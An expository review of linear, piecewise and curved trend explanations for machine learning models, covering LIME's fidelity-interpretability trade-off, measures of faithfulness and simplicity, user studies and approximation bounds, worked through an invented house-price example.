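# Linear and non-linear trend explanations of machine learning models: faithfulness against simplicity

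## Trend explanations and the trade-off claimed for them

A trend explanation describes how a machine learning model's output changes as one of its inputs changes. "Each extra bathroom adds $17,000" is a trend explanation of a model that predicts house prices. Most work on these explanations concerns models that predict from tables, where every input is a named attribute such as living area, age or income.

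A linear trend explanation gives an attribute a single fixed rate of change, which a person can read as a weight or a straight line. An additive curve explanation gives each attribute its own curve and adds up the contributions. Statisticians call a model of this form a generalized additive model, or GAM. A piecewise linear explanation uses several straight segments or linear models, each valid in a stated range. One line or one curve per attribute cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one attribute depends on the value of another. For example, a second bathroom may add more to the price of a large house than to that of a small one.

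People want such explanations because many trained models are too complex for a person to follow directly. These are called black-box models. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) also applies the term to models that a company keeps secret. A common remedy is for an analyst to fit a simpler model g, called a surrogate, to the outputs of the black-box model f and present g as an explanation of f. The analyst can do this without seeing inside f, by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs.

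A global explanation covers all the inputs that f might receive, while a local explanation covers one prediction and the cases near it, which form its neighbourhood. The analyst fits and judges the local surrogate on those nearby cases.

### Faithful to the model, accurate about the world

An explanation can go wrong through low predictive accuracy, when the model poorly matches the true outcomes, or through low descriptive accuracy, when the explanation poorly captures what the model has learned (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019, *Interpretable machine learning*). For surrogates, descriptive accuracy is usually called faithfulness, or fidelity, and means how closely the outputs of the surrogate g match those of the model f.

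A surrogate can be perfectly faithful to a model and still be far from the true values. In *Comparables XAI*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained a model on house sales in King County, USA, and the model missed the true prices by $107,800 on average. A surrogate that copied it perfectly would miss them by the same amount.

The phrase "accuracy–interpretability trade-off" is ambiguous, and writers switch between its meanings. If an analyst keeps the black-box model f and only chooses a surrogate for it, making the surrogate simpler reduces its faithfulness but leaves f's predictions unchanged. If the analyst instead uses a simpler model to make the predictions, that model is its own explanation, so faithfulness is complete and any loss is in predictive accuracy. Murdoch and colleagues mean this second choice when they describe a common conflict between predictive and descriptive accuracy.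 *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) treats the quantities separately, in an inequality that relates the complexity of the environment, the performance of the AI, and the faithfulness and interpretability of the explanation.

### A house price that bends with size

A small invented example makes the difference concrete. Let a model price houses from living area alone by the rule

f(x) = 100 + 25x²

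where the price is in thousands of dollars and x is the living area above 1,000 square feet, in thousands. A 2,000-square-foot house has x = 1. Houses spread evenly from x = 0 to x = 4. Nobody would need an explanation of so short a formula, but it can stand in for a model that nobody can read, and its errors are easy to work out by hand.

The straight line with the smallest squared error over these houses is 33.3 + 100x. According to this line, an extra thousand square feet adds $100k, but the model's rate of change is 50x, which is $50k at x = 1 and $150k at x = 3. Splitting the range at x = 2 and fitting a line to each half gives 83.3 + 50x for the smaller houses and −116.7 + 150x for the larger ones. The two lines happen to meet at the split.

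| Living area (sq ft) | x | Price: model | Price: one line | Price: two pieces | Rate: model | Rate: one line | Rate: two pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 33.3 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 125 | 133.3 | 133.3 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 2 | 200 | 233.3 | 183.3 | 100 | 100 | 50 below, 150 above |
| 4,000 | 3 | 325 | 333.3 | 333.3 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 500 | 433.3 | 483.3 | 200 | 100 | 150 |

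*Prices in $k; rates in $k per extra 1,000 square feet.*

At 2,000 and at 4,000 square feet, the single line and the two pieces give the same price, $8,300 above the model's, so someone who only wants a price can use either. But an owner considering a small extension needs the rate, and the single line's rate is double the model's at 2,000 square feet and two thirds of the model's at 4,000. An explanation can therefore be close to the model's output at a point and still give the wrong trend there. It can also give the right trend where its output is far off. The single line matches the model's rate only at 3,000 square feet, where its price is $33,300 too high.

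Suppose the 2,000-square-foot house actually sells for $140,000. The line's estimate of $133,300 is then more accurate than the model's $125,000, but the line is still an unfaithful surrogate because its estimate doesn't match the model's.

### LIME's formula for the trade-off

The standard formula for choosing a surrogate comes from LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, a method for explaining single predictions of any model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set it out under the heading "Fidelity-Interpretability Trade-off", and ten years later the review *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) still uses it to express fidelity. The explanation ξ(x) of a case x is

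ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

The symbols have these meanings:

- G is the family of surrogates on offer, for instance all linear models or all decision trees.
- π_x is a measure of closeness to x. It defines the neighbourhood by giving nearby inputs a large weight and distant ones a small weight.
- L(f, g, π_x) is the loss: how badly g departs from f in that neighbourhood. LIME takes the squared gap between the two outputs for each input, multiplies it by the input's weight, and adds up the results.
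- Ω(g) is the complexity of g. For a linear model it can be the number of weights that are not zero, for a decision tree its depth.

LIME first generates variants of the case. In a text, it removes words at random. For a row of a table, it draws each attribute separately from a normal distribution with that attribute's mean and standard deviation, as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* describes. LIME then runs every variant through f and weights it by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original case and σ, the kernel width, controls how fast the weight falls with distance. It selects K attributes with Lasso, a form of regression whose penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and fits the weights of those K by least squares. With 5,000 variants and a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, the whole procedure took less than three seconds on a laptop in 2016.

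When f bends, the fitted slope depends heavily on the kernel width. Suppose variants of the house at x = 1 are drawn from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the example's houses, and distance is measured in standard deviations. The model's own rate at that house is $50k per thousand square feet. A width of 0.25 gives a slope of about $52k, 0.75 gives $61k, and 3 gives $91k. As the width grows further, the slope approaches the global line's $100k. Molnar found that LIME's Python code sets the default width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 0.75 for a table with one column. The slope at that width is too steep because the variants cluster around the middle of the data, so the house has more larger neighbours than smaller ones.

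In this example, every width at least gets the sign right, because the price curve only rises. Molnar's chapter gives a one-attribute example in which changing the width can reverse the explanation, and calls the choice of neighbourhood an unsolved problem for tabular data.

A line fitted to a narrow neighbourhood can be inaccurate outside it. The line that touches the model's curve at x = 1 is 75 + 50x, and it is very faithful for houses of about 2,000 square feet. At 5,000 square feet it gives $275k where the model gives $500k. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that local faithfulness does not imply global faithfulness, and concede that if f is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that local surrogates are most reliable where the model is nearly linear in the chosen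 neighbourhood and the variants resemble real data.

The formula can be used only once someone has decided how to weigh faithfulness against simplicity. L is in squared units of the output (here, squared thousands of dollars) and Ω is a count of weights, so adding them requires a conversion factor. Yao and colleagues include one explicitly, a multiplier λ on the simplicity term, but someone still has to choose λ. LIME instead sets a hard limit by making Ω zero for up to K weights and infinite beyond that. The user picks K, and the algorithm only minimises the loss within that limit.

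A complexity measure that counts attributes also does not penalise a curve more than a straight line. Ribeiro and colleagues restrict G to linear models before fitting, so the optimisation does not compare lines with curves. They suggest that an estimate of faithfulness could guide the choice between families of surrogates, and that comparing those families in studies with real users would be interesting, but they leave both to future work.

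### Lines, curves and steps

Zhang and colleagues depict a choice among three kinds of trend explanation. Linear trends are the most interpretable and the "least accurate or faithful". Non-linear trends are more accurate, but more complex and harder to interpret. They place their own method, a stepwise trace, between the two. The trace starts from a house with a known price and changes its attributes in small steps until it matches the house in question. Each step is a straight segment, so the trace is a piecewise linear explanation.

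One half of the claimed trade-off, that non-linear explanations can be at least as faithful as linear ones, is close to a mathematical certainty. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines one model as more expressive than another if it can approximate at least every function that the other can. Two segments with the same slope and no gap between them form a single line, so a family of two-piece explanations contains all the straight lines. The best two-piece fit can therefore never have a larger loss than the best line on the same inputs, though if f is almost straight, the second piece reduces the loss very little.

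The other half, that people find lines easier than steps and steps easier than curves, is a claim about people, and no such argument supports it. Zhang and colleagues place their four example-based methods on the same two axes in a second plot, but note that the positions are "illustrative only rather than factual". Their experiments made comparisons only with unadjusted examples and two kinds of linear explanation. No participants were shown a curve, so the experiments did not test where curves belong in this ordering.

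An earlier chart of this type, long in circulation, plots learning methods by accuracy and interpretability. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, used it to illustrate the announcement of its explainable AI programme. Rudin objects that the chart was not based on data and that neither axis had a scale. The chart concerned predictive accuracy, so the objection does not apply directly to surrogates, but the three-way picture is also best read as a hypothesis.

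### Who holds what

Those who think simplification is necessary argue that readers can only understand so much. Ribeiro and colleagues hold that a linear model with hundreds of active attributes is not interpretable, even if a person can inspect every weight.

Several philosophers have also defended simplification itself. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) compares LIME to the idealised models of science, which misrepresent their targets in some respects but still yield a high degree of understanding. The related conference abstract *Idealization and Explainable AI* (2022) argues that simplification makes explanations legible to people without technical training, because a linear equation drops the attributes that hardly matter and brings out the pattern in those that do. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies to Rudin that science has not historically demanded strict fidelity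 to the truth, and tries to distinguish idealisation from deception.

*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) qualifies this defence by asking that a simplified model be as faithful as possible and that its limitations be fully disclosed. "$100k per extra thousand square feet" fails the second condition because it omits that the increase varies with house size. "$100k on average, less for small houses and more for large ones" does better, but is longer.

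Rudin, the best-known critic, argues that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", because a completely faithful one would equal the original model and make it unnecessary. She also argues that if a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, a person who cannot tell which cases fall in the other 10% has no reason to trust any single explanation. The first argument shows only that some error exists, which Sullivan can accept. The second is stronger, but it weakens if the analyst can report where the surrogate fits badly, as one easily could for the house prices.

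Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its attributes, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS seems to be non-linear, and that it may not use race beyond its correlation with those two attributes. If the score varies non-linearly with age, a linear surrogate cannot fit that relationship fully, and some of the leftover variation can affect the weight of any attribute that correlates with age. A surrogate can thus match the outputs well and still mislead about which attributes the model uses. Rudin would call such surrogates "trends" or "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

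She proposes replacing the black box with a model that people can read, arguing that the loss of predictive accuracy is often negligible for data with meaningful attributes. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) takes the same side, while *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the matter as contentious. Replacement would move the choice between lines and curves into the model itself. A curve would then be faithful by construction, but it would still be an open question how well it predicts and whether anyone can read it.

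## How faithfulness and simplicity are measured

Researchers have not agreed on a single measure of faithfulness or of simplicity. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed the formulas in use and found papers that use the same name for different quantities or different names for the same quantity. For example, *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a fidelity score for which higher is better, while *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss, so lower is better. The choice of measure matters because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another, as in the house-price example.

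### Scores for matching the model's output

The plainest measure is the mean absolute error. An analyst runs n inputs through both the model f and the surrogate g and averages the gaps:

MAE(g, f) = (1/n) Σ |f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)|

Mean absolute error is in the units of the output. For the example's houses, where f(x) = 100 + 25x², it is $25,700 for the single line and $6,400 for the two pieces. Every dollar of error counts the same, so many small errors can hide a few large ones. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) therefore separates the expected error from the worst-case error, which is the largest error for any input. The single line is most wrong at the two ends of the range, where it is $66,700 too low, while the two pieces are never off by more than $16,700.

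Many papers report R² instead:

R²(g, f) = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²

Here f̄ is the average of the model's outputs. A perfect surrogate scores 1, one that predicts f̄ for every house scores 0, and one that does worse than that scores below 0. The single line scores 0.9375 and the two pieces score 0.996. With true outcomes in place of f's outputs, the same formula measures predictive accuracy, so it helps to check which one a paper means.

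Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the division makes the score relative to how much the outputs vary. Suppose an analyst fits a new line only to the houses between 1,000 and 1,500 square feet. That line also has an R² of exactly 0.9375, but its mean absolute error is about $400. R² alone therefore doesn't show how large the errors are in dollars.

A surrogate with a high R² can also fail to reproduce what made the model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured how well linear surrogates reproduced the outputs of neural networks. Some surrogates scored high but lost the networks' advantage over simpler models, and several predicted the true outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a simple model already captures most of the variation, a surrogate can score well by reproducing only that part.

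Rank correlation is more lenient still, because it checks only whether the surrogate puts the cases in the same order as the model. *Petal-X* (2024) used it to judge linear surrogates of SCORE2, a model of cardiovascular risk, and accepted them because they scored slightly higher than the existing SCORE2 charts. That is a sensible threshold if doctors already rely on the charts. But the single line for house prices would have a perfect rank correlation of 1, since its predicted prices and the model's both always rise with size.

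For local surrogates, Yao and colleagues give a version of R² that weights each input by its closeness wᵢ to the case:

local R² = 1 − Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − f̄_w)²

where f̄_w is the weighted average of the model's outputs. The score depends heavily on the neighbourhood. Take the 2,000-square-foot house, and count all houses within some distance equally and none beyond it. A line fitted to the houses within 1,000 square feet of it scores 0.9375. Within 500 square feet the best line scores 0.984, and within 250 it scores 0.996. An analyst can thus raise the score just by explaining fewer houses. The global line does badly on this test: among houses of 1,500 to 2,500 square feet it scores −0.18, so quoting the neighbourhood's average price would be more faithful.

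*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* computes R² on the points generated around each case and averages the scores over the dataset. This average can hide cases where the fit is very poor. Yao and colleagues ask analysts to state how they defined the neighbourhood and to report coverage, the fraction of test cases where the local fit is acceptable.

Analysts should measure an explanation's faithfulness before interpreting it, whichever score they use. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) compared four ways of explaining a neural network that marks written answers, all using the same observable features of the answers. The version with theory-driven categories was easy to interpret but reproduced considerably less of the network's scoring. An analyst who chose it for its readability would have been interpreting a poor approximation of the network.

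### Right prices, wrong rates

All of these scores compare outputs, but people use a trend explanation to learn a rate of change. The single line has an R² of nearly 0.94, yet its rate of $100k per thousand square feet is wrong by $50k or more for houses below 2,000 or above 4,000 square feet, which make up half of the houses. Below about 2,330 square feet, the line overstates the model's rate by at least 50%.

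One can also apply the R² formula to the rates. The model's rate averages exactly $100k over these houses, so the single line does no better than the average, and its R² for rates is 0. The two pieces have an R² of 0.996 for prices but 0.75 for rates.

A few published measures do look at changes. One that Subhash and colleagues describe, local infidelity, compares how much the model's output and the explanation's output change when an input moves from x to x′:

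local infidelity = average of [(f(x′) − f(x)) − (g(x′) − g(x))]²

If the owner of the 2,000-square-foot house adds 500 square feet, the model's predicted price rises by $31,250 and the single line's rises by $50,000, a difference of $18,750.

In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) apply a similar idea to networks that classify images. The rates at which the network's output changes with each pixel look like noise, so popular methods smooth them, in effect explaining a smoother surrogate of the network. The researchers call the difference between the network's explanation and the surrogate's the "explanation gap".

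Measures of change, in turn, can miss errors in value. A surrogate that put every house exactly $1 million above the model's price would have a local infidelity of zero. It therefore makes sense to report both the error in values and the error in changes for a trend explanation, and to state the size of the input change. The size matters for models built from decision trees because their output moves in jumps, so their rate of change at a single point is almost always zero.

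### Counting terms, pieces and turns

Most measures of simplicity are counts. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe a widely used proxy, which is that compact models with few attributes and few interactions are generally easier to understand. LIME's Ω can measure the number of non-zero weights or the depth of a tree. Analysts also count rules, and the natural count for a piecewise linear explanation is the number of pieces or regions.

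A few researchers have also tried to include the shape of a curve. *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2023) counts the attributes, the interactions, and the attributes whose effect is non-monotone, meaning that it rises in some places and falls in others. Counting a curve's turning points gives a finer measure. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2022) reports a search that minimised four quantities at once: prediction error, the number of attributes, the complexity of each attribute's own effect, and interaction strength, which is the share of the variance that the separate effects cannot explain.

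Rao uses a more abstract measure, Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that computes g. It does not depend on how someone draws or phrases the explanation. However, no algorithm can compute it in general, and a short program may be hard to read.

The proxies disagree even about the house prices:

| Proxy | One line | Two pieces | Exact curve |
|---|---|---|---|
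| Attributes used | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turning points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight segments | 1 | 2 | no finite number |
| Numbers needed to write it down | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The line, the two linear pieces and the exact curve are equally simple if simplicity is measured by the number of attributes or turning points. Only the number of segments ranks them in the familiar order, from the line as simplest to the curve as most complex. The curve is simpler than the two pieces if the measure is formula length, because 100 + 25x² needs only two constants and an exponent, while the pieces need two intercepts, two slopes and a split. The choice of measure therefore partly determines which explanation is judged best.

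### Timing people

For charts, researchers can also count visual chunks, the separate shapes a reader has to take in. All these counts are guesses at how simple readers will find an explanation, and researchers can also test readers directly. They can time how long people take to read or use an explanation, or ask them to recall it without looking at it. They can also ask people to use the explanation to predict the model's output for a given input, which is called forward simulation, or to answer "what if" questions about whether or how the output would change if an input changed.

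In forward simulation, scoring people's answers against the explanation measures only whether they can use it. Scoring them against the model's predictions also counts the explanation's errors. For example, someone who correctly applies the single line to a 5,000-square-foot house will still miss the model's price by $66,700.

The most detailed timings come from two linked experiments by largely the same team: *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used decision sets, which are lists of if–then lines. The researchers wrote the sets by hand about the food preferences or medical treatment of invented aliens, so that participants couldn't answer from prior knowledge.

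In the 2018 experiment, participants saw observations about an alien, an explanation and a recommendation, and judged whether the recommendation fitted. The team recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and analysed the 452 who passed its checks, mainly practice questions. The 2019 experiment had 900 recruits, of whom 367 were included in the analysis. It added a forward simulation, in which people chose the recommendation themselves, and a "what if" question about changing one observation.

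The researchers varied the number of lines in the explanation (from 2 to 10), the number of terms in each line's output (2 or 5), how often conditions recurred, and the number of new concepts (from 1 to 5). Some explanations defined a new concept on its own line, such as "windy" for "checking the news or coughing", and used the word in later lines. Others left the concept unnamed and repeated the whole phrase wherever it was needed.

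| Change to the explanation | 2018, recipes | 2018, medicine | 2019, recipes | 2019, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 | +3.3 | +1.0 | +1.2 |
| One more output term per line | +1.3 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.4 |
| One more concept | +8.4 | +4.6 | +5.9 | +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +2.4 | +2.1 | +0.9 | +1.9 |
| Concepts spelled out instead of named | −15.3 | −11.8 | −7.9 | −13.0 |

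*Estimated change in response time, in seconds, among correct answers.*

New concepts added the most time per unit in every column. The other comparisons are less stable. In 2019 a new concept added as much time as five or six extra lines, but in 2018 only about as much as one and a half or two. An extra line added more time than an extra output term in 2018 and less in 2019. Some of the small effects could also be due to chance. In 2019, repetition had no statistically significant effect, and the number of lines had a significant effect in only one of the two settings. So these experiments don't establish the conversion factor between faithfulness and simplicity that LIME's formula leaves unspecified.

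The type of question affected people's performance at least as much as the explanation did. In the 2019 experiment, "what if" questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than forward simulation, and people got more of them wrong. This matters for trend explanations, which are mainly used to answer "what if" questions. The complexity of the explanation had no significant effect on accuracy, probably because the researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty appeared as extra time.

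### Are fewer terms easier?

Within one format, more complex explanations are usually harder for people to work with. Every kind of added material in the table slowed participants down on average, and they also tended to rate the more complex explanations as harder to use or lower in quality.

The rule does not hold across formats. People were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the explanation spelled out concepts within fewer, longer lines than when it split the same logic into more, simpler lines. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that separate definitions may make an explanation harder to scan. A piecewise linear explanation also splits one long statement into short ones, and the reader has to find the one that applies, so it might slow readers in a similar way. This is only an analogy, since none of these participants saw a numerical trend or a graph.

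Explanations with the same number of terms can also differ in how well they read. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *The Price of Interpretability*, treat an explanation as a series of steps that a reader takes one at a time. Their example predicts a child's age from standardised height and weight:

age = 2.12 × height − 0.94 × weight

A reader who starts with height has a rough model with a mean squared error of 1.13, which falls to 0.25 when weight is added. A reader who starts with weight begins with the idea that heavier children are younger, and the error at that stage is 4.74, worse than the 2.04 of a model with no terms. Both readers end with the same two coefficients, so counting terms does not distinguish the two routes. The researchers add that someone who cares about an accurate first step may prefer a longer route. They argue this from examples and did not test it on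 people, but Lage and colleagues cite earlier studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to understand.

The number of terms is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing between an explanation with five weights and one with ten, but a much weaker basis for choosing between a line, a piecewise function and a curve.

### A curve instead of a single score

A single faithfulness score also conceals how much complexity it took to reach it. Rao proposes evaluating explanations by an explicit trade-off between complexity and error, and defines the function that describes it:

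ε_f(k) = the lowest error that any explanation of complexity k or less can reach

The function never rises as k grows, for the same reason that the best two pieces never fit worse than the best line. Read the other way, it gives the least complexity needed for a chosen error. With the number of equal pieces as the measure of complexity, the house prices give this curve:

| Pieces | Mean error ($k) | Worst error ($k) | R² for prices | R² for rates |
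|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.7 | 66.7 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 16.7 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 7.4 | 0.9992 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 0.9998 | 0.94 |

A reader who wants prices may well stop at two pieces, because a third reduces the average error by only $3,500. A reader who wants rates needs four pieces to do as well as one line does for prices. Neither could judge from "R² = 0.996" alone how many pieces are enough.

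The rows of the table form a Pareto front. *ASP-Assisted Symbolic Regression* (2025), which searches for equations that describe fluid flow, defines this as the set of solutions that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Two pieces that split at 2,000 square feet have a mean error of $11,200 and are not on the front, because splitting at 3,000 gives a smaller error with the same number of pieces. Bertsimas and colleagues plot the same kind of front with predictive accuracy in place of faithfulness, and use it to find how much accuracy is lost at a given level of interpretability.

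With a front, the analyst does not have to fix a penalty or a limit on complexity in advance, and readers can compare methods at equal complexity. But any flaw in the proxy for complexity also affects the front. If the analyst counts the numbers needed to write the explanation down, the exact curve for house prices needs three and has no error, while the two pieces need five and err by $6,400 on average. The piecewise explanation, meant as a compromise, therefore does not appear on the front.

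## Theory: how closely straight lines and pieces can follow a curve

How much a straight line differs from a curve depends on how sharply the curve bends and how wide a range the line covers. For a single attribute, a short calculation uses these to limit the error and find how many pieces a given accuracy requires. When attributes interact, there can be far too many pieces for anyone to read.

### One attribute

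Let f be the model's response to one attribute over an interval of width h. Let M be the largest size of its second derivative there, which is the speed at which the rate of change itself changes. Some straight line then stays within

Mh²/16

of f over the whole interval. To find one, draw a line that crosses the curve at two points, p and q. By a standard formula for interpolation, the gap at any input x is

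f(x) − line(x) = ½ f″(z) (x − p)(x − q)

for some point z in the interval. The second derivative is at most M in size, so the remaining task is to keep the product (x − p)(x − q) small. The best choice puts p and q about 0.35h on either side of the middle. The product then reaches h²/8 in size at the middle and at both ends, and is smaller elsewhere. Half of M times h²/8 is Mh²/16. If the second derivative equals M throughout, no line can do better.

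The house-price model f(x) = 100 + 25x² has M = 50 everywhere and a range of width 4, so the limit is $50,000. The line 50 + 100x reaches this limit. It is $50,000 too low for the smallest and largest houses and $50,000 too high at 3,000 square feet. The least-squares line has the same slope and smaller errors in the middle, but it is $66,700 too low at the ends.

Cutting the range into k equal pieces divides h by k and the worst error by k², so doubling the number of pieces cuts that error to a quarter. The model's rate of change varies by at most Mh across an interval of width h, so a slope halfway between the extremes is wrong by at most Mh/2. Doubling the number of pieces therefore only halves the worst error in the slope.

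| Pieces | Width of each (sq ft) | Worst price error ($k) | Worst rate error ($k per 1,000 sq ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 12.5 | 50 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 3.1 | 25 |
| 8 | 500 | 0.8 | 12.5 |

Three pieces keep every price within $10,000 of the model's, but it takes ten to keep every rate within $10,000 per thousand square feet.

The same formula applies to a local surrogate. A neighbourhood that extends r on either side of the case has width 2r, so the best line errs by at most Mr²/4. An analyst who will accept an error of up to $5,000 can use one line for all houses within about 630 square feet of the 2,000-square-foot house.

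The bound fails for models whose predictions jump, such as those built from decision trees. If the predicted price jumps by $60,000 at some living area, a straight segment across the jump is at least $30,000 off on one side, however short the segment is. Only a split at exactly that point removes the error. A large collection of trees can jump at hundreds of points, mostly by small amounts, and it may then be better to treat the steps as a rough curve.

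### Several attributes

Suppose a model uses six attributes and the analyst divides each into four ranges. If the prediction is the sum of the attributes' separate effects, the explanation needs four segments for each of six curves, or 24 in all. In the worst case the errors also add up, so if the error on each curve is at most $3,000, the total error is at most $18,000.

If the attributes interact freely, the slope for living area may differ with every combination of the other five attributes. The explanation then needs a separate linear model for each of 4⁶ = 4,096 regions. Each model has six slopes and an intercept, for a total of 28,672 numbers. Allowing interactions only between pairs of attributes makes the explanation much smaller, since 15 pairs with 16 combinations each give 240 cells.

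Rao proves a general version for models whose output never changes faster than a fixed rate L. Rao scales each of the d attributes to run from 0 to 1, divides their range into a grid of equal boxes, and gives each box one constant output. Keeping the error to at most δ takes about L√d/(2δ) boxes along each attribute, or about (L√d/(2δ))^d boxes in total. With six attributes, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of boxes by 64.

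This proves that a grid of that size is enough, not that every model needs one. A perfectly linear model also has a maximum rate of change, yet a single formula explains it. Rao adds a lower limit on the error of short explanations. Solving that limit for the explanation's length gives a length that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, so it does not confirm, as Rao claims, that exponential growth is unavoidable.

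A counting argument shows that the size of the explanation must grow exponentially for the most irregular models. Suppose the model's output has a small bump, either up or down, in each of the 4,096 regions. There are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ such models, and an explanation whose error is smaller than the height of a bump can match only one of them. For most of these models, the explanation therefore needs about one bit per region.

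How much this matters in practice depends on the data. A thousand houses can fall into at most 1,000 of the 4,096 regions, so if an explanation covered every region, at least three quarters of it would describe kinds of houses that are not in the data.

### Explanations shorter than the model

Several recent theorems apply to any explanation that is simpler than its model, whatever its form. Rao measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and proves that an explanation clearly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If the two agreed on every input, the short program that computes the explanation would also compute the model, so the model would be just as simple. This result makes precise Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong".

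The theorem is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't give a useful estimate of how large the error is. Rao's accompanying lower limit is the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a yes-or-no model, that difference is a wrong answer, but for a model that predicts prices, it may be one cent.

Rao also states a theorem with a definite error rate, for models that give a random yes or no for each of the N possible combinations of their attributes. According to the theorem, for almost every such model, any explanation shorter than roughly N bits is wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation could list 60% of the answers and give the more common answer for the rest, which would make it wrong for at most 20% of the inputs. The counting in Rao's proof supports the claim only for explanations of up to about 0.18N bits. This still limits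 how well short explanations can match a model without any pattern, but a model that predicts well from a table usually does so because it has found a pattern.

*Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* takes the performance of the AI into account as well. Leaving out a constant and some logarithmic terms, its inequality is

average of −log Q(y | x) + average length of the explanation ≥ average complexity of y given x

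Here x is an input, y is the right answer, and Q(y | x) is the probability that the AI gives to that answer. The first term is small when the AI performs well. The inequality holds because a completely faithful explanation lets a computer reproduce Q, and given Q, a code of about −log Q(y | x) bits is enough to pick out y. The explanation and the code together form a program that generates the right answer, so their combined length can't be less than the answer's complexity.

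If the right answers are complex and the AI is good, a completely faithful explanation must therefore be long. This is a serious restriction for systems that write long texts or generate images. It hardly restricts a model of house prices, because a price in whole dollars below $1 million takes at most 20 bits to write down. The inequality sets no minimum length for an explanation that is allowed to be off by $12,500, and the paper leaves partial faithfulness to future work. An analyst still needs the curvature of the model, or a measurement, to learn how large the error of a trend explanation has to be.

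### Choosing the regions

Equal pieces are best for the house prices because that curve bends by the same amount everywhere. For most models, the pieces should be short where the response bends and long where it is nearly straight. With several attributes, the regions could have almost any shape, and trying every division of the data quickly becomes impossible.

Ahuja, Zame and van der Schaar (2018), in *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations*, make the search manageable by considering only regions that follow the order of the model's outputs. They use dynamic programming, a technique that builds the solution of a large problem from stored solutions of smaller ones. In its basic form, the method works as follows:

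1. Run all the cases through the model f and sort them by output.
2. For every stretch of consecutive cases, from i to j, fit one linear model and record its total squared error, G(i, j).
3. Let V(p, q) be the smallest total error for dividing the first p cases into q groups. Compute it from smaller problems as

V(p, q) = the minimum over n of V(n, q − 1) + G(n + 1, p)

If the last group starts just after case n, the method has already stored the best arrangement of the cases before it. The method can therefore find the best overall arrangement by trying every n, without listing every possible arrangement.

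Ahuja and colleagues prove that no other division of this kind has a smaller squared error on the cases used for fitting. They also prove that, with enough randomly drawn cases, the error on new cases is very likely to be close to the lowest possible for such a division.

The restriction to output order is harmless if price only rises with size, because sorting by output is then the same as sorting by size, and the guarantee covers every way of cutting the range. It is severe if the model's response is a symmetrical V. Two lines fit the V exactly, one for each arm, but a group that follows the order of outputs includes parts of both arms, and the best line through both is flat. Ahuja and colleagues deal with this by also letting the method divide each stretch of outputs into clusters of similar cases, but their proof about new cases doesn't cover that version.

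The tests used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and always four regions. On 506 records of Boston housing, the mean squared difference from the forest was 16.8 for a single linear model and 21.2 for a decision tree with four leaves. Cutting the sorted outputs into four equal groups reduced it to 5.8, and optimising the cuts reduced it to 3.4. Most of the improvement over the single linear model therefore came from using four regions rather than from optimising the cuts. On 20,640 records from California, an approximate version of the optimisation had an error of 0.076, against 0.084 for equal groups. The approximation took 700 seconds, while the exact method would have taken three days.

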